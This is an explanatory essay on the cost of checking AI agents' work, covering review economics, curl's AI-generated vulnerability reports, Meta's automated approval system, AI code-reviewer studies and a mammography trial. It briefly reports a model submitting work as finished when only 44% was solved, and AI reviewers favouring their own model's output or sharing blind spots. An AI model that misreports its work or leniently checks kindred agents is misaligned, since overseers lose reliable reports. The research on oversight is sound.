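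Now suppose each fault also costs people outside the firm $5,000, perhaps because it leaks their data. With 1% of changes faulty and 60% detection, a $50 review prevents $60 of losses on average. The review is worth doing, but the firm has no financial reason to do it because only $30 of those savings go to the firm.

A firm that requires human approval for every change can also save money by letting reviewers skim. The table compares the half-hour review with a six-minute skim that catches 15% of faults, again assuming that 1% of changes are faulty.

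| | Cost | Loss the firm avoids | Loss everyone avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour review | $50 | $30 | $60 |
| Six-minute skim | $10 | $7.50 | $15 |

The firm loses $20 on the full review and $2.50 on the skim, so skimming is the cheaper way to comply with its own rule. The full review is better for everyone taken together, with a total net benefit of $10, compared with $5 for the skim.

The rule depends heavily on the estimate of the loss. If one fault in a thousand costs the firm $5 million and the rest cost $5,000 each, the average loss per fault is about $10,000, and the half-hour review pays for itself even when only 1% of changes are faulty. A firm that has never had a $5 million fault could easily leave such a loss out of its estimate. The rule also does not account for the delay that review causes or the knowledge it spreads.

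Checking work can cost far more than producing it. In a 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the software developer Daniel Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assessing every finding, at 30 minutes each, would take $128,000 of security engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan. If the engineers read only the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high-severity, the bill would be about $36,000, still more than 100 times the cost of the scan.

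### A model of checking in the whole economy

Catalini and colleagues apply this kind of comparison to every task in the economy. Their model begins with two costs for each task.

The cost to automate a task is

c_A = H / [K × (A + P)].

H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a company's private knowledge. Agents take over the task once their cost, c_A, falls below the wage of a person who could do it. Doubling computing power halves that cost.

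The cost to verify the result is

c_H = w(S) × t / S.

In this formula, S is the reviewer's experience, w(S) is the wage for that level of experience, and t is the feedback time, or the time it takes to find out whether the work was right. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to show. The formula does not include computing power, so adding more of it does not lower the cost of human review, even though it makes the work cheaper to produce.

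People can afford to verify a task if the cost of verifying it, c_H, is below a budget, B. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to verify. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify.

The following invented figures for 100 tasks show what happens as computing power grows.

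| | At first | With more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do cheaply | 50 | 100 |
| People can afford to check | 40 | 40 |
| Both (verifiable share) | 30 | 40 |
| Measurability gap | 10 | 60 |
| Agents can do cheaply, but people can't afford to check | 20 | 60 |

At first, agents can do 20 tasks that people can't afford to check. The gap is only 10 because the calculation subtracts 10 other tasks, which people can check and agents can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues accept that the last row is the one that matters for risk.

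They then explain why firms would deploy agents on those tasks anyway. The harm from unverified work is

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L,

where τ measures how closely the agents' aims match what people want, s is the verifiable share and L is the amount of work that agents do. A firm chooses its verification budget to minimise the cost of checking plus ℓ × X, where ℓ is the price it pays for each unit of harm. If ℓ is close to zero, checking only lowers profit. The firm then cuts its verification budget and keeps its agents running, so unverified deployment is rational for the firm even when it is harmful overall. The half-hour review that costs the firm $50 and saves it $30 is a small case of the same thing.

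### How much of the conclusion the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues assume values for wages, verification budgets and computing power instead of estimating them, so their model can't show how much unverified work there is or how quickly it will grow.

Part of the conclusion also follows from the definitions. In the model, agents can take over anything that people can measure, and a check is a kind of measurement. Once software can carry out a check, such as running a set of tests, the check counts as execution, so human verification includes only the checks that machines can't do. That makes it unsurprising that human verification is the bottleneck. The gap widens for a similar reason, because computing power grows in one formula and is absent from the other.

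In an extension of the model, AI can check AI, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues assume that the checking AI shares many blind spots with the AI that did the work, so that cheap checks mostly create false confidence. Experiments are needed to find out how many blind spots they share.

The formula's treatment of feedback time is also debatable. It multiplies an expert's wage by the whole time until the outcome is known, even if the expert spends only half an hour on the review. Catalini and colleagues defend this by arguing that the expert remains responsible until then. But a firm can set money aside or buy insurance against a late failure, and either costs less than two years of an expert's wages. The model probably overstates how hard it is to verify work with slow feedback.

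The effect of expertise on the cost of review is also uncertain. The core model holds wages fixed, so checking costs less when reviewers are more experienced. In a later extension, wages rise faster than experience, so checking costs more. For example, if a reviewer with twice the experience takes half the time but earns three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Only wage data could show which version is right.

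The evidence from software partly fits the model. At the company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as output grew, much as the model implies. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study put more labour into review instead. Both outcomes are possible in the model if Chen and Stratton's firms had more to lose from faults. A proper test would compare similar firms that bear different shares of the damage they cause, to see whether those that bear more of it review more.

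However, the argument about incentives holds under any of the definitions, as long as review costs the firm more than it saves the firm and outsiders bear some of the loss.

### Paying reviewers to stay alert

The break-even rule assumes that a reviewer paid for half an hour of checking spends the full half hour on it. Employers can rarely observe this directly. They see whether a problem turned up later, and when the AI is nearly always right, a careless reviewer's record looks almost as good as a careful one's.

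Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a bonus for each item that turns out to be correct. A careful check catches every mistake but takes effort that the reviewer values at $5. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking turns one item in ten from wrong to right, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $500, and at 0.1% it must be at least $5,000. The firm also pays the bonus on every correct item, including those the AI got right without help.

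Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complicated schemes that depend only on observed accuracy also become more expensive as p falls, but for a risk-neutral reviewer their minimum cost grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the linear minimum rises a hundredfold and the other triples. Both grow without limit as p approaches zero.

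A lower error rate therefore affects both sides of the break-even rule. It reduces what a review saves and raises what the firm must pay to get a careful one. According to Wharton, a rational firm might respond by delaying better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. A more attractive option is AI that fails in predictable places, because people can concentrate on those.

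The proof assumes that pay can't fall below zero. If the firm could fine reviewers, it could pay $6 per item and charge $600 for each missed mistake. With mistakes in 1% of items, a careless reviewer would lose the $6 on average, and a careful one would keep it. Few employers could collect such fines, though they can withhold a promotion or dismiss someone. The model also leaves out pride in the work and loyalty to colleagues. It therefore fits people who label data for a fee per item better than salaried engineers who review their own team's code.

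Experiments give the theory some support. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people without a suitable incentive accept AI recommendations by default, even when their own judgment would have been better. Joint human-AI performance improved when people were offered bonuses aimed at the cases where their judgment should add the most. But they completed fewer tasks, and some relied too little on the AI where it was clearly better.

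Yin and colleagues propose planting known mistakes and paying reviewers for each one they catch. If 5% of items contain a planted mistake and the reviewer earns a little over $100 per catch, checking each item carefully is worth the $5 of effort. This costs a little over $5 per item however accurate the AI becomes. Reviewers must be unable to tell planted mistakes from real ones, or they will look only for the planted ones. Planted mistakes can also be used to measure how well reviewers detect mistakes.

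### The market for reviewers

If qualified reviewers are scarce, firms should be competing for them and paying them more. Catalini and colleagues predict that the best-paid experts will move to a few large companies that can afford to guarantee agents' work.

The evidence so far concerns hours more than pay. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study got more review mostly by reassigning existing employees, so they lost the code those employees would otherwise have written, a loss that would not show up in wages.

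Hiring data don't show firms rushing to hire senior reviewers either. Raymond and Dillon found a drop in junior hiring that shifted the mix towards experienced people, but firms didn't necessarily hire more of them, and the data predate most agent-written code. A direct test of scarcity would compare the pay of engineers who mainly review code with that of equally experienced engineers who mainly write it, before and after agents arrived.

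The market for outside reviewers may also be limited. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) applies transaction-cost economics, a theory of when firms should buy a service and when they should do the work themselves. It favours checking AI output in-house because the work requires knowledge of the particular organisation, the need for it recurs constantly, and nobody can fully specify an adequate check in advance. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a related argument about firms that buy agents' work from suppliers. Agents make such work cheaper to order but no easier to defend, so buyers who must answer for the result gain less from the market. The paper adds that this obstacle should shrink if it comes only from a lack of good evaluation tools.

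Both arguments are theoretical. They apply less to checks that need only general skill, such as searching for common security faults, which companies have paid outsiders to do for years. Someone who knows the code then has to decide whether each finding is real and how much it matters.

Buyers can also save expert time. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that pay AI providers according to results. Poor evaluation makes these contracts more expensive, but thorough evaluation can cost more than it saves. The paper's contracts let the buyer look at an initial result and then pay for detailed evaluation only in selected cases.

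### Costs shifted onto open-source maintainers

In open-source projects, people who create work for reviewers usually pay nothing for the review. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program and code library that Stenberg founded and still leads. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. No company owns curl, but Stenberg works on it full time and some maintainers sell support, so it has more money for review than a purely volunteer project.

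In 2019 curl began a bug bounty that paid outsiders for reports of security vulnerabilities. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. The rewards went to the people who found the faults, while curl's own team had to assess every report, real or not. In September 2025 the team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, as Stenberg (2025) described in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Each assessment took hours to days and usually involved several team members.

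AI made plausible reports very easy to write. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025. If each report takes the team four hours to assess, finding one real vulnerability took about 27 hours at the old rate and takes at least 80 at the new one. At $100 an hour, the team does at least $8,000 of unrewarded work for every $1,150 reward.

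Stenberg tried several ways to discourage careless reports. According to LWN, a news site about free software, a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards, and the number of reports dropped substantially.

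Reports picked up again from about March, and this time most were accurate. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. Better models probably explain more of this change than curl's decision to end the bounty. Accurate reports are more useful than invented ones, but they take longer to process because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them.

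The curl project then refused all vulnerability reports in July so that its maintainers could rest, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Krčmář, in *Projekt curl nebude v létě přijímat hlášení o chybách*, reports an exception for senders with a paid arrangement. About ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of 24 October 2026. On 26 October, curl began handling reports of low or medium severity in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg hoped that outsiders would share the work, but he accepted that each report would take as much effort as before and that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit a weakness.

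In November, Anthropic's scanner for open-source code sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked to join the scheme. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' verdicts on the claims.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Some reports came with a patch that was almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Of the 41 real problems, 11 were still waiting two weeks after the email arrived. Stenberg considered the reports high-quality but thought far too many of them presented a bug as a vulnerability, and said curl might leave the scheme if the findings stayed this trivial.

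The maintainers can't solve the problem by ignoring such reports. Anthropic had recently found a high-severity vulnerability in curl, the kind that users most need fixed. If the maintainers decline to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and someone else will register it.

The break-even rule applies in reverse to curl. When a firm skips review, it saves money and outsiders bear part of the loss. Curl's maintainers do the checking, and most of the benefit goes to its billions of users. Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to buy support contracts, which would pay for more developers. Some do. In August he spent a week adding 93 security fixes to older versions that only these customers receive, according to his weekly letter of 23 August 2026.

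curl was unusual at first. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that ran its bounty, showed that comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had seen no meaningful rise in reports by January 2026. By October, Stenberg's talk on the flood of reports named more than two dozen affected projects, including Ruby, Firefox and the Linux kernel.

### Limits and fees for submitters

Projects can try to shift some of the review work back to contributors. Rahman and colleagues use the term reviewability debt for the work that reviewers take on when a generated change arrives without a clear reason, evidence that it works or a person who will look after it. Many projects now have rules against this. In a study that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories examined had a policy on AI. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and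 51% required disclosure. curl's disclosure policy asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long generated text. Such rules are easy to adopt, but someone has to enforce them, and curl's experience with its declaration form suggests that people ignore rules when nobody can check compliance.

Limits on the number of submissions are easier to enforce. In October 2026, curl reduced the number of pull requests a contributor may have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. The preprint server arXiv limits each submitter to two papers a month, according to Naito.

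Naito's argument for limits rests on growth rates. Suppose the amount of material to review grows 30% a year, and a patent office has twice the capacity it currently needs. Without new staff, it runs out of capacity in 2.6 years. Doubling its staff gains another 2.6 years. If a limit halves the growth rate to 15%, the original staff can cope for five years. If the growth stops, they can cope indefinitely. More generally,

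years until overload = ln(capacity ÷ current load) / ln(1 + growth rate),

so extra capacity enters only through a logarithm. The formula assumes that capacity stays fixed. If training and better tools let capacity grow as fast as the load, the office never becomes overloaded.

Even with a limit per person, total submissions can grow because agents allow more people to submit and one person can use several accounts. Naito therefore also proposes a cap on the total load that an institution accepts, measured by features it can count without judging the content, such as pages and patent claims. Submissions beyond the cap would have to wait. In simulations with assumed inputs, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. It could also delay urgent, honest submissions, and wealthy applicants could more easily withstand the wait.

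Charging for submissions would make the people who create review work pay for it directly. Stenberg rejected a fee for vulnerability reports because handling international payments and refunds would add work, and because the fee would deter some people with genuine findings. Charging only for false reports would avoid deterring them but raise little money now, since 41 of Anthropic's 45 reports described real problems. To cover the cost of assessment, a project would have to charge for accurate reports too.

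A firm can more easily charge its own teams for review because it controls both the teams and the reviewers. If the team that runs an agent had to pay $50 from its budget for each half-hour review, it would submit only changes that it valued at more than the charge, and it would have a reason to make them quick to read. The firm would also need to monitor the quality of reviews, because if reviewers skimmed, the charge would understate the cost of a proper check.

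### Liability and insurance

Limits and fees control how much work reaches reviewers. They don't give a firm a reason to review its own agents' changes carefully, but liability can. In the example with a fault rate of 1%, if the firm had to compensate outsiders for their $5,000 loss, each $50 review would save it $60, so it would choose to review. Enforcement would have to be fairly reliable, because a review would cover its cost only if outsiders recovered at least two thirds of their losses. If they recovered half, a review would save the firm only $45.

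Liability works less well against the worst failures. A small company has little reason to prevent damage beyond what its assets could cover. Some harm also appears years later or affects so many people so slightly that nobody sues. In these cases, the price a firm pays for harm (ℓ in the model by Catalini and colleagues) stays low regardless of the law.

A firm can require an engineer to sign off on each change and then blame that engineer when something fails. Naito cites the "moral crumple zone", in which a person is held responsible for an automated system without having real control over it. An engineer who has six minutes per change can't do the half-hour review that would justify the signature. Making the firm liable creates a better incentive, because the firm decides how many changes its agents submit and how much time reviewers get.

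Insurance can cover a large loss, and Catalini and colleagues expect it to become central. They predict that software companies will sell guaranteed results and compete on how cheaply they can verify agents' work and absorb the losses when that work fails. This would probably favour a few companies with a lot of capital. The forecast comes from their model, not from data on premiums or claims.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to review. If an insurer covers every loss for a fixed premium, a $50 review saves the firm nothing. To preserve the incentive, the premium has to depend on how well the firm reviews, which an insurer can't learn from approval records. The insurer could instead ask what share of deliberately planted faults the firm's reviewers catch, and charge less as that share rises.

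Making open-source maintainers liable for flaws would add to the costs of people who already do unpaid work for others. As Stenberg points out in *ignore the slop* (2026), open-source projects typically give no guarantee, so no law forces curl to fix its flaws. Its maintainers do have contractual duties to their paying support customers. It would be better to make companies that sell products containing curl liable, because they can spend some of the revenue from those products on review. If a company had to pay when a flaw in curl harmed its customers, it might find that funding another maintainer through a support contract cost less than bearing the risk.

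## How much of the checking machines can do

A firm that finds human review too expensive can have software do the checking instead. Premise 4 is that safety needs checks only qualified people can make. If software could make those checks as well, firms could use agents safely without finding more reviewers.

### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus argues that agents serve each purpose of code review at least as well as people do. An agent can trace data through a program and read every change without tiring, while people are unreliable at catching deep errors of logic. Automatic formatters already handle much of the style work, and an agent can check systematically for known classes of security weakness. Knowledge used to spread when a reviewer happened to explain something, but an agent can explain every change in writing.

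Monperrus also argues that human review of agents' code gives little assurance, because the code looks plausible and passes its tests, so reviewers approve it without real scrutiny. Monperrus proposes instead that a separate agent review the code and a person read only a summary of what the agents agreed. The person would step in when the agents were uncertain or the risk passed a set threshold.

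The paper has less evidence that agents find faults well. It relies partly on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems and tests decide whether each fix works. SWE-bench measures how well agents write code, and its tests accept some wrong fixes. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that, of 14,446 fixes that had passed the tests in one version of the benchmark, 18.6% failed a stricter set. The case for ending human review depends on two questions that Monperrus lists for future research: how well agents detect faults compared with human reviewers, and whether reviewing agents share one another's mistakes.

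### Projects that require or forbid human review

According to Newman and colleagues, OWASP and Debian call for human review because of security and the need for a person to take responsibility. Better AI reviewers could eventually resolve the security concern, but not the concern about responsibility, which doesn't depend on how many faults a reviewer finds.

StrongDM's ban on human review would be a good test of Monperrus's argument if the company's fault rates were known. Newman and colleagues mention that online critics have questioned the quality of public code from such projects, but they give no figures for faults or incidents. The OpenAI project that made human review optional had only hundreds of users, so it is weak evidence about software that many people depend on. Judging whether such projects are safe would require knowing how many serious faults reach their customers per change,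 and how that rate compares with similar products whose changes people review.

AI companies are also giving more of the checking to machines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who said Anthropic was at a stage where automatic reviews check agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who wrote that staff now have one model read another's output, whereas people were still reading the code about a model generation earlier.

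### How Meta merges changes without a reviewer

Meta has published the most detailed account of automated approval at a large company. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), approves some code changes by itself and sends the rest to people. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why the company built it. Over a year, changes per developer rose 51% and lines per human-merged change rose 106%, or roughly three times as much code per developer. Reviewers got to a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours.

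A change goes through five stages.

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR looks at where the change came from. If a fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in many places, engineers approve the script once and its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. Other changes come from an AI tool that follows a "runbook", a prewritten prompt for a job such as removing unused code. They qualify only if the runbook has caused no production incidents in 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected its work. A person's change qualifies if the author has a suitable role and belongs to a team that is on call for problems. Open-source code and code covered by financial reporting law always go to a human reviewer.
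2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. Trusted runbooks can use automatic approval for the safest half of changes, and most other automated sources for the safest fifth. For changes by people, the default is the safest twentieth.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code. It approves the change only if every part belongs to a safe category, such as added logging or tests, and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. A single sign of a bug or security weakness disqualifies the change.
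4. **Deterministic checks.** Automated builds and tests must give acceptable results, and RADAR blocks changes to certain files. Some of these checks run before the AI review.
5. **Landing.** An automated change merges after a delay, during which a person can still stop it. A person's change can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards unless it also meets stricter criteria.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change was "over 330%" lower than with human review. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that the median was more than four times as long with human review.

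### Why RADAR's changes cause so few incidents

RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so they should have a low incident rate whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags a tenth of all changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 10,000 changes cause 100 incidents. The 1,000 flagged changes would cause 60 of them, a rate of 6%, and the other 9,000 would cause 40, a rate of 0.44%. The flagged group's rate would be more than 13 times as high even if both groups got the same review. RADAR's thresholds are stricter than this, and it also requires runbooks to have a clean record.

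Selection could therefore explain most of the fiftyfold gap in incidents. The much smaller gap in reverts fits this explanation, since the score mainly predicts incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that the rates do not estimate its effect. The rates also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including those it did not merge itself.

To isolate the effect, Meta could send a random half of the changes that pass all five stages to human reviewers as well. Any difference in incidents would then be due to the human review. The trial would have to be very large. If other changes cause one incident per thousand, as assumed earlier, RADAR's cause one per 50,000, and all 331,720 merged changes would have caused about seven. If human review halved that rate, detecting the difference would take around 4.5 million changes, most of a year's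 work even at RADAR's peak pace.

An easier method would be to compare how often changes are reverted on either side of the risk threshold, using records Meta already has. Changes just inside the threshold are almost as risky as those just outside it, but only those outside require human review. If changes just inside were reverted no more often than those just outside, human review would seem to add little at that level of risk.

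Meta also relaxed one threshold from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half. Adams and colleagues say this did not make the system less safe, but they give only one revert rate and one incident rate for the whole rollout, so readers can't compare the periods before and after. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, human review adds little to changes like these, but the experts made that judgment already knowing what had gone wrong.

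RADAR is good evidence that a company can identify a large group of changes that seldom do harm when no human reviews them. Identifying these changes is enough to free reviewers for riskier work. RADAR is much weaker evidence that an AI reviewer would catch the faults a person catches in that work.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects, all of which people had confirmed and fixed. The researchers chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 500 that they had missed. They traced each bug to the change that introduced it, then had an AI reviewer read that change without telling it that there was a bug.

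| Share of bugs found | Bugs people had caught | Bugs people had missed | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (by design) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, in its first five comments | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The best AI reviewer found nearly two thirds of the bugs that people had missed, which is a serious problem for premise 4. Dropping the human reviewers would still lose the bugs that they caught and the AI missed, about 10% of the total. The comparison doesn't show whether people or AI are better at finding bugs, because the test was designed so that people had caught 50% of the bugs in it, and nobody knows how many bugs in these projects remain undiscovered.

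AI reviewers are also improving quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in 2026, found 47.7% of the same bugs, and Anthropic has released newer models since Opus 5. A review by Opus 5 cost $2.97 on average. Under the earlier assumptions of a $5,000 loss and 60% detection, a review at that price breaks even when one change in 1,000 is faulty, compared with one in 60 for a $50 human review.

AI reviewers' detection of bugs fell by up to 25.5% in two large private repositories at one company. A reader could see the bug in the changed lines alone in 46.1% of the open-source cases, but in only 22.8% of the company's. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of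 file.

Most failures came after the AI had opened the right file. Across the leading models, AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of attempts and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it relied on the comment beside the condition and the description of the change, which both stated what the code was supposed to do.

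The study doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review on changes with only one known bug each, but some of the other comments may have identified real problems. In *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers told to find every hidden issue also reported many that weren't real. Companies sometimes report the share of automated comments that developers resolve, which was 73.8% in a deployment at Beko. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a developer can close a comment without fixing anything.

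Shen and colleagues did measure false alarms. They had three newer Claude models review 90 agent-written fixes that had passed their tests, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The best result came from Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, a setting that makes the model do more work before it answers. It rejected 30 wrong fixes and two correct ones. At low effort it rejected only 18 wrong fixes and again two correct ones.

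If 2% of 1,000 changes were faulty, the high-effort reviewer would catch about 11 of the 20 faults and object to about 56 sound changes. Someone would have to work out which objections were right.

These figures may understate how well Opus 5.5 did. For 32 of the 55 "wrong" fixes, the stricter test may have checked for a requirement missing from the original problem report, so approving some of them could have been reasonable. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses this kind of AI reviewer. Their conclusion that no setting made a strong safeguard goes against the company's interest.

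### When writer and checker share blind spots

A second AI review adds most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 25% of faults will together miss about 6% if their misses are independent, but still 25% if they always miss the same faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are closer to missing the same faults, because they share training data and design. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, the reviewing model can only check whether the code is consistent with itself.

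Experiments suggest that the findings of different model reviews overlap heavily but far from completely. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two fresh sessions of that model shared 52.2% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song discarded some sessions because of doubtful or failed records, and the models are no longer current.

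A reviewer's skill may matter more than whether it is a different model from the one that wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that couldn't run the code then had the option of rewriting each solution.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
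| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three others. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13. A weaker reviewer that is allowed to edit code can evidently do harm, although one that only comments gives the author a chance to disagree.

Models can also recognise many of their own mistakes when asked to look for them. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable and showed each one to the model that had written it. The models flagged 78.7% as vulnerable. The test included no safe programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%.

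Another problem with using language models as judges is that they favour text they generated themselves, according to 2024 research cited by Song. If the same holds for code, an AI reviewer would be too lenient towards an agent that runs on the same model, and the firm using them might not notice.

### Why AI review has not relieved reviewers

Nearly everyone in the survey by Newman and colleagues had some experience of AI review, and 82% had used it themselves. 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said it had made them worse. Yet people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not, and people who used it more often did not report less difficulty.

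AI review probably didn't cause the difficulty. Interviewees said they had turned to it because they were overloaded, and one built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The survey doesn't show how these people would have coped without AI review, so it may still have helped them.

However, the way people use these tools limits how much time they can save. Of the respondents who had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, 89% checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. More than half of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. If a person still has to read both the change and the comments, AI review may improve the result without saving time. It saves more time when the author deals with the comments before asking for human review, a practice respondents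 found among the most helpful. It saves the most when no person reviews the change afterwards, as with RADAR or the many unreviewed changes at the company where automated review overtook human review.

### Tests, proofs and random samples

Automated tests take less effort than any other substitute for reading. Once someone has written a test, it can check every later change with very little further work. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of. The wrong fixes in the study by Shen and colleagues had all passed the benchmark's tests. Jarmak describes another experiment in which one model submitted finished work in every trial, but an outside check found it had solved only 44% of the tasks. Stricter tests catch more faults, but they can also reject good work because it differs from the solution their author had in mind.

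A formal proof covers every case at once. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language that lets a program such as Lean check that each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, nobody has to read it to know that the formal statement is true, however long the proof is and whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a person still has to confirm that it is the statement they meant to prove. In Lean, for example, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a formula can mean something different from what a mathematician would expect.

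A proof about software can also be correct but miss a requirement. A company could prove that its program never refunds more than the original payment, and the program could still let support staff issue large refunds without the second signature that company rules require, because nobody included that rule in the statement to be proved. Proof can still save a lot of review, since checking a one-page statement takes much less time than reading thousands of lines of code. It works best for parts with a short, stable definition of correct behaviour, such as encryption or a sorting routine. For a shopping website, writing down everything customers and managers expect could take longer than reviewing the code.

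By reviewing a random sample of changes, a firm can estimate roughly how many faults are getting through, but it won't catch the faults in changes outside the sample. Sampling also takes a lot of reading when faults are rare. If reviewers examine 300 changes thoroughly and find no serious fault, up to 1% of all changes could still have one, at the usual 95% confidence. At half an hour each, those reviews would take 150 hours, nearly four days' work for the team of 20 reviewers.

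Measuring an AI reviewer's detection rate this way is even harder. Jarmak notes that if 2% of changes are faulty, a sample of 100 contains about two faults, so a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. A firm can get a better estimate by sampling more of the changes it suspects and then adjusting for how common such changes are.

A sample can also test whether anyone understands the work. *Comprehension Audits* proposes that independent auditors pick important pieces of AI research and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. If nobody could explain a key part, work on it would stop until somebody could. According to the paper, the prospect of an audit would make people more careful with all their work, including the parts auditors never examine. The paper reports no trial of the idea.

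### A randomised trial in breast screening

Medicine has tested automated triage much more rigorously than software has. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, as described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

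About 90% of examinations had only one reader, so 100 examinations took about 110 readings instead of 200. This agrees with the 44.2% cut in reading that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which 1.5% of each group had a false positive.

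Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a clear result. They are the closest equivalent to faults that escape code review. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

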